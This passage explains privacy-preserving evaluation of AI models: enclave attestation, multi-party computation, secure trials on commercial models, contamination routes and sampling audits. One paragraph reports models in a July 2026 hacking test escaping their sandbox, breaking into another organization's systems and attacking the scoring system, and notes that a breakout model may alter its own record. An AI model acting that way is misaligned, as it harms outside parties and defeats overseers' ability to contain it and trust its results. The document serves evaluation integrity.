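The hardware isolates a program from the rest of the computer and encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's operator can't look inside. The isolated area is called an enclave. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe how a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other can use one:

1. The enclave starts the agreed software and creates a new pair of encryption keys.
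2. The chip computes a hash of the software and signs it, together with the public key, using a secret that nobody can extract from the chip. This signed statement is called an attestation.
3. The developer and the auditor check the attestation, then use the public key to send the encrypted model and the encrypted test.
4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and outputs the overall result.

It then publishes a second attestation, which in simplified form is

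$$A = \mathrm{Sign}\big(H(M),\, H(C),\, H(D),\, R\big)$$

where $H$ is a hash function, $M$ the model, $C$ the test code, $D$ the questions and $R$ the result. Anyone can use this to check that two models took exactly the same test, without seeing the questions. The enclave has no permanent storage, so no copy of the questions remains there for later training.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which have no graphics processor. It ran Llama-3.1-8B at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. They report that the enclave costs 21.7 times as much, but their own prices of \$5.80 and \$0.12 per 100,000 tokens give a ratio of about 48. The 21.7 figure matches a comparison with an ordinary processor without an enclave.

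Because memory was limited, the model's weights had to be stored in 4 bits each. The 4-bit model scored 51.4% on MMLU, while the 16-bit version on the graphics processor scored 58.9%. The 4-bit model did about as badly outside the enclave, so the enclave didn't cause the lower score. The 1% overhead that Rajore and colleagues measured shows that secure graphics processors avoid most of the slowdown. But Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that the H100 didn't support secure computation across several processors, so a model had to fit into the memory of one, and many of the largest models don't.

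Both parties also have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to attack enclaves. Running the same test on hardware from several manufacturers would make the result more trustworthy, since an attacker would have to compromise every manufacturer's hardware to fake it. But it would also make the questions and weights less safe, because an attacker could leak them by breaking any one enclave.

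### Computing on numbers that neither side can read

TRUCE's cryptographic option removes the need to trust a manufacturer. It uses EzPC, a system for secure multi-party computation, which lets the two owners jointly compute a result without revealing their inputs. A textbook method for multiplying two secret numbers illustrates the idea, although EzPC's protocols are more elaborate.

Suppose the test owner has $x = 6$, a number from an encoded question, and the model owner has a weight $w = 4$. In advance, a setup step gives the test owner a random number $a = 10$ and the model owner a random number $b = 1$. It also splits their product, 10, into two random parts, $c_1 = 3$ for the test owner and $c_2 = 7$ for the model owner. The test owner sends $x - a = -4$, and the model owner sends $w - b = 3$. Each then computes a share of the answer:

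$$\text{test owner: } (w - b)\,a + c_1 = 33, \qquad \text{model owner: } (x - a)\,w + c_2 = -9$$

The shares add up to 24, which is $6 \times 4$. Each side has seen only a number that the other disguised with a random mask. The two sides can use their shares as inputs to the next step without adding them first, and combine only the final result.

A language model performs billions of multiplications for every token, and its other operations also require the machines to exchange data. For Llama-2-7B, these exchanges came to about 39 GB per passage. Rajore and colleagues connected their machines at 24 gigabits per second, but over a 1-gigabit connection, exchanging the data for all of LAMBADA would take about 18 days. LAMBADA requires only a one-word answer for each passage, and a model that writes out its reasoning would need further rounds of computation for each token.

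EzPC also assumes that both sides follow the protocol. Stricter protocols don't need this assumption, but Rajore and colleagues describe the systems that rely on it as the most efficient. For now, cryptographic testing is realistic only for small models and short answers.

### Trials with real models

Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tried secure hardware in 2024 with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for working with other organizations' private data. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes the test, which ran on an H100. It used GPT-2, an open model, in place of one of Anthropic's, and took its questions from a public biology dataset, so neither side had a real secret at risk.

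The first tests that kept both the model's weights and the prompts secret followed in August 2026. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the auditing organization AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unreleased prompts. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes AVERI's test. Google loaded the uncompressed weights into an enclave with an H100. AVERI used prompts that no model had processed, taken from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the responses and had its own staff grade them. If the enclave worked as intended, Google has not seen the prompts and AVERI can use them again, whereas a test through an API would have required AVERI to trust Google not to look at them.

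However, the enclave ran on Google's own cloud, so AVERI was relying on a Google product, along with NVIDIA's chip, to keep its prompts secret from Google. Flash-Lite is also a small model, and Google had already published results for the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. The trials show that the method works for a commercial model, but they don't yet show that it works for the largest ones.

Hospitals also need to protect their data. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that MedPerf, a platform for testing medical AI, now uses secure hardware to hide patient data from developers and developers' code from hospitals. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on tests that protect both sides and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

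### What a sealed test can't prevent

A private test keeps its own questions out of training data, but Angulo and colleagues list four other ways in which contamination can inflate a score:

- The model may have trained on the documents from which the questions came. A secret genetics test based on published case reports has this problem from the start.
- A question may ask for a prediction about something that had already happened when the model's training data ended.
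- The questions may be new but follow a pattern that the model has practised many times.
- The model may find the answers during the test.

Sealing the environment helps with the last of these if the model has no network access. An agent that needs the web can still find leaked answers, and it also reveals parts of the questions to the search engine.

Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, models taking a hacking test escaped their sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain them, and broke into another organization's systems. The operator had deliberately relaxed their safety settings. It first said that the models had reached an answer key, but an independent investigation concluded that they were attacking the scoring system. An enclave mainly stops outsiders from looking in, so Schnabl and colleagues also sandbox the model inside it. Angulo and colleagues recommend monitoring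 the boundary separately, because a model that breaks out may also alter the record of what it did.

### Cost, access and independent checks

Al-Lawati and colleagues object to private testing partly because developers can't be expected to share their weights and because testing through an API exposes the questions. The August trials largely resolve both problems for models that fit on the available hardware. Their other objections concern cost, how often models are tested, and independent checks.

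The additional computing costs little on a secure graphics processor, but organizing a test can be expensive. OpenMined thanks Google's security, legal and engineering staff for their work on the trials, and a small open-source project has no such departments. The test owner can run an open model without secure hardware, but then has to pay for the computing. Jacovi and colleagues similarly complain that leaderboards with hidden answers are costly to maintain and often shut down. They looked at five leaderboards and found that, on average, the developers of 4.2 models per leaderboard had cited its dataset but used the public practice questions instead of submitting results.

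A sealed environment hides the questions but still reveals the score, so it needs a limit on how often developers can test a model. Such limits slow down developers' work, but they also restrict the repeated submissions that Ishida and colleagues used to raise scores on a private leaderboard.

For independent checks, Rajore and colleagues propose that an auditor inspect a random sample of the questions. If a share $\alpha$ of the questions is sound, the chance that $\kappa$ randomly chosen ones all pass is about $\alpha^\kappa$. A benchmark in which only 95% are sound would pass a check of 100 questions with a probability of

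$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$$

The test owner might show the auditor good questions and then use different ones. To prevent this, the owner first publishes a cryptographic commitment to every question, which hides the text but makes later changes detectable. The enclave can then check that it has received the same questions. Only the auditor sees the sampled questions, so they can stay in use, unlike those a CRD's curator makes public. Rajore and colleagues admit that such an audit may still miss problems and that private data is harder for other researchers to use.

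Anyone could run a CRD on an open model without permission, whereas every test on TRUCE needs the agreement of both owners. The CRD loses this advantage with closed models, because the provider would have to cooperate either way. In a sealed test, though, the model reads the actual questions, so no translation can distort the ranking and there is no public file to decode.
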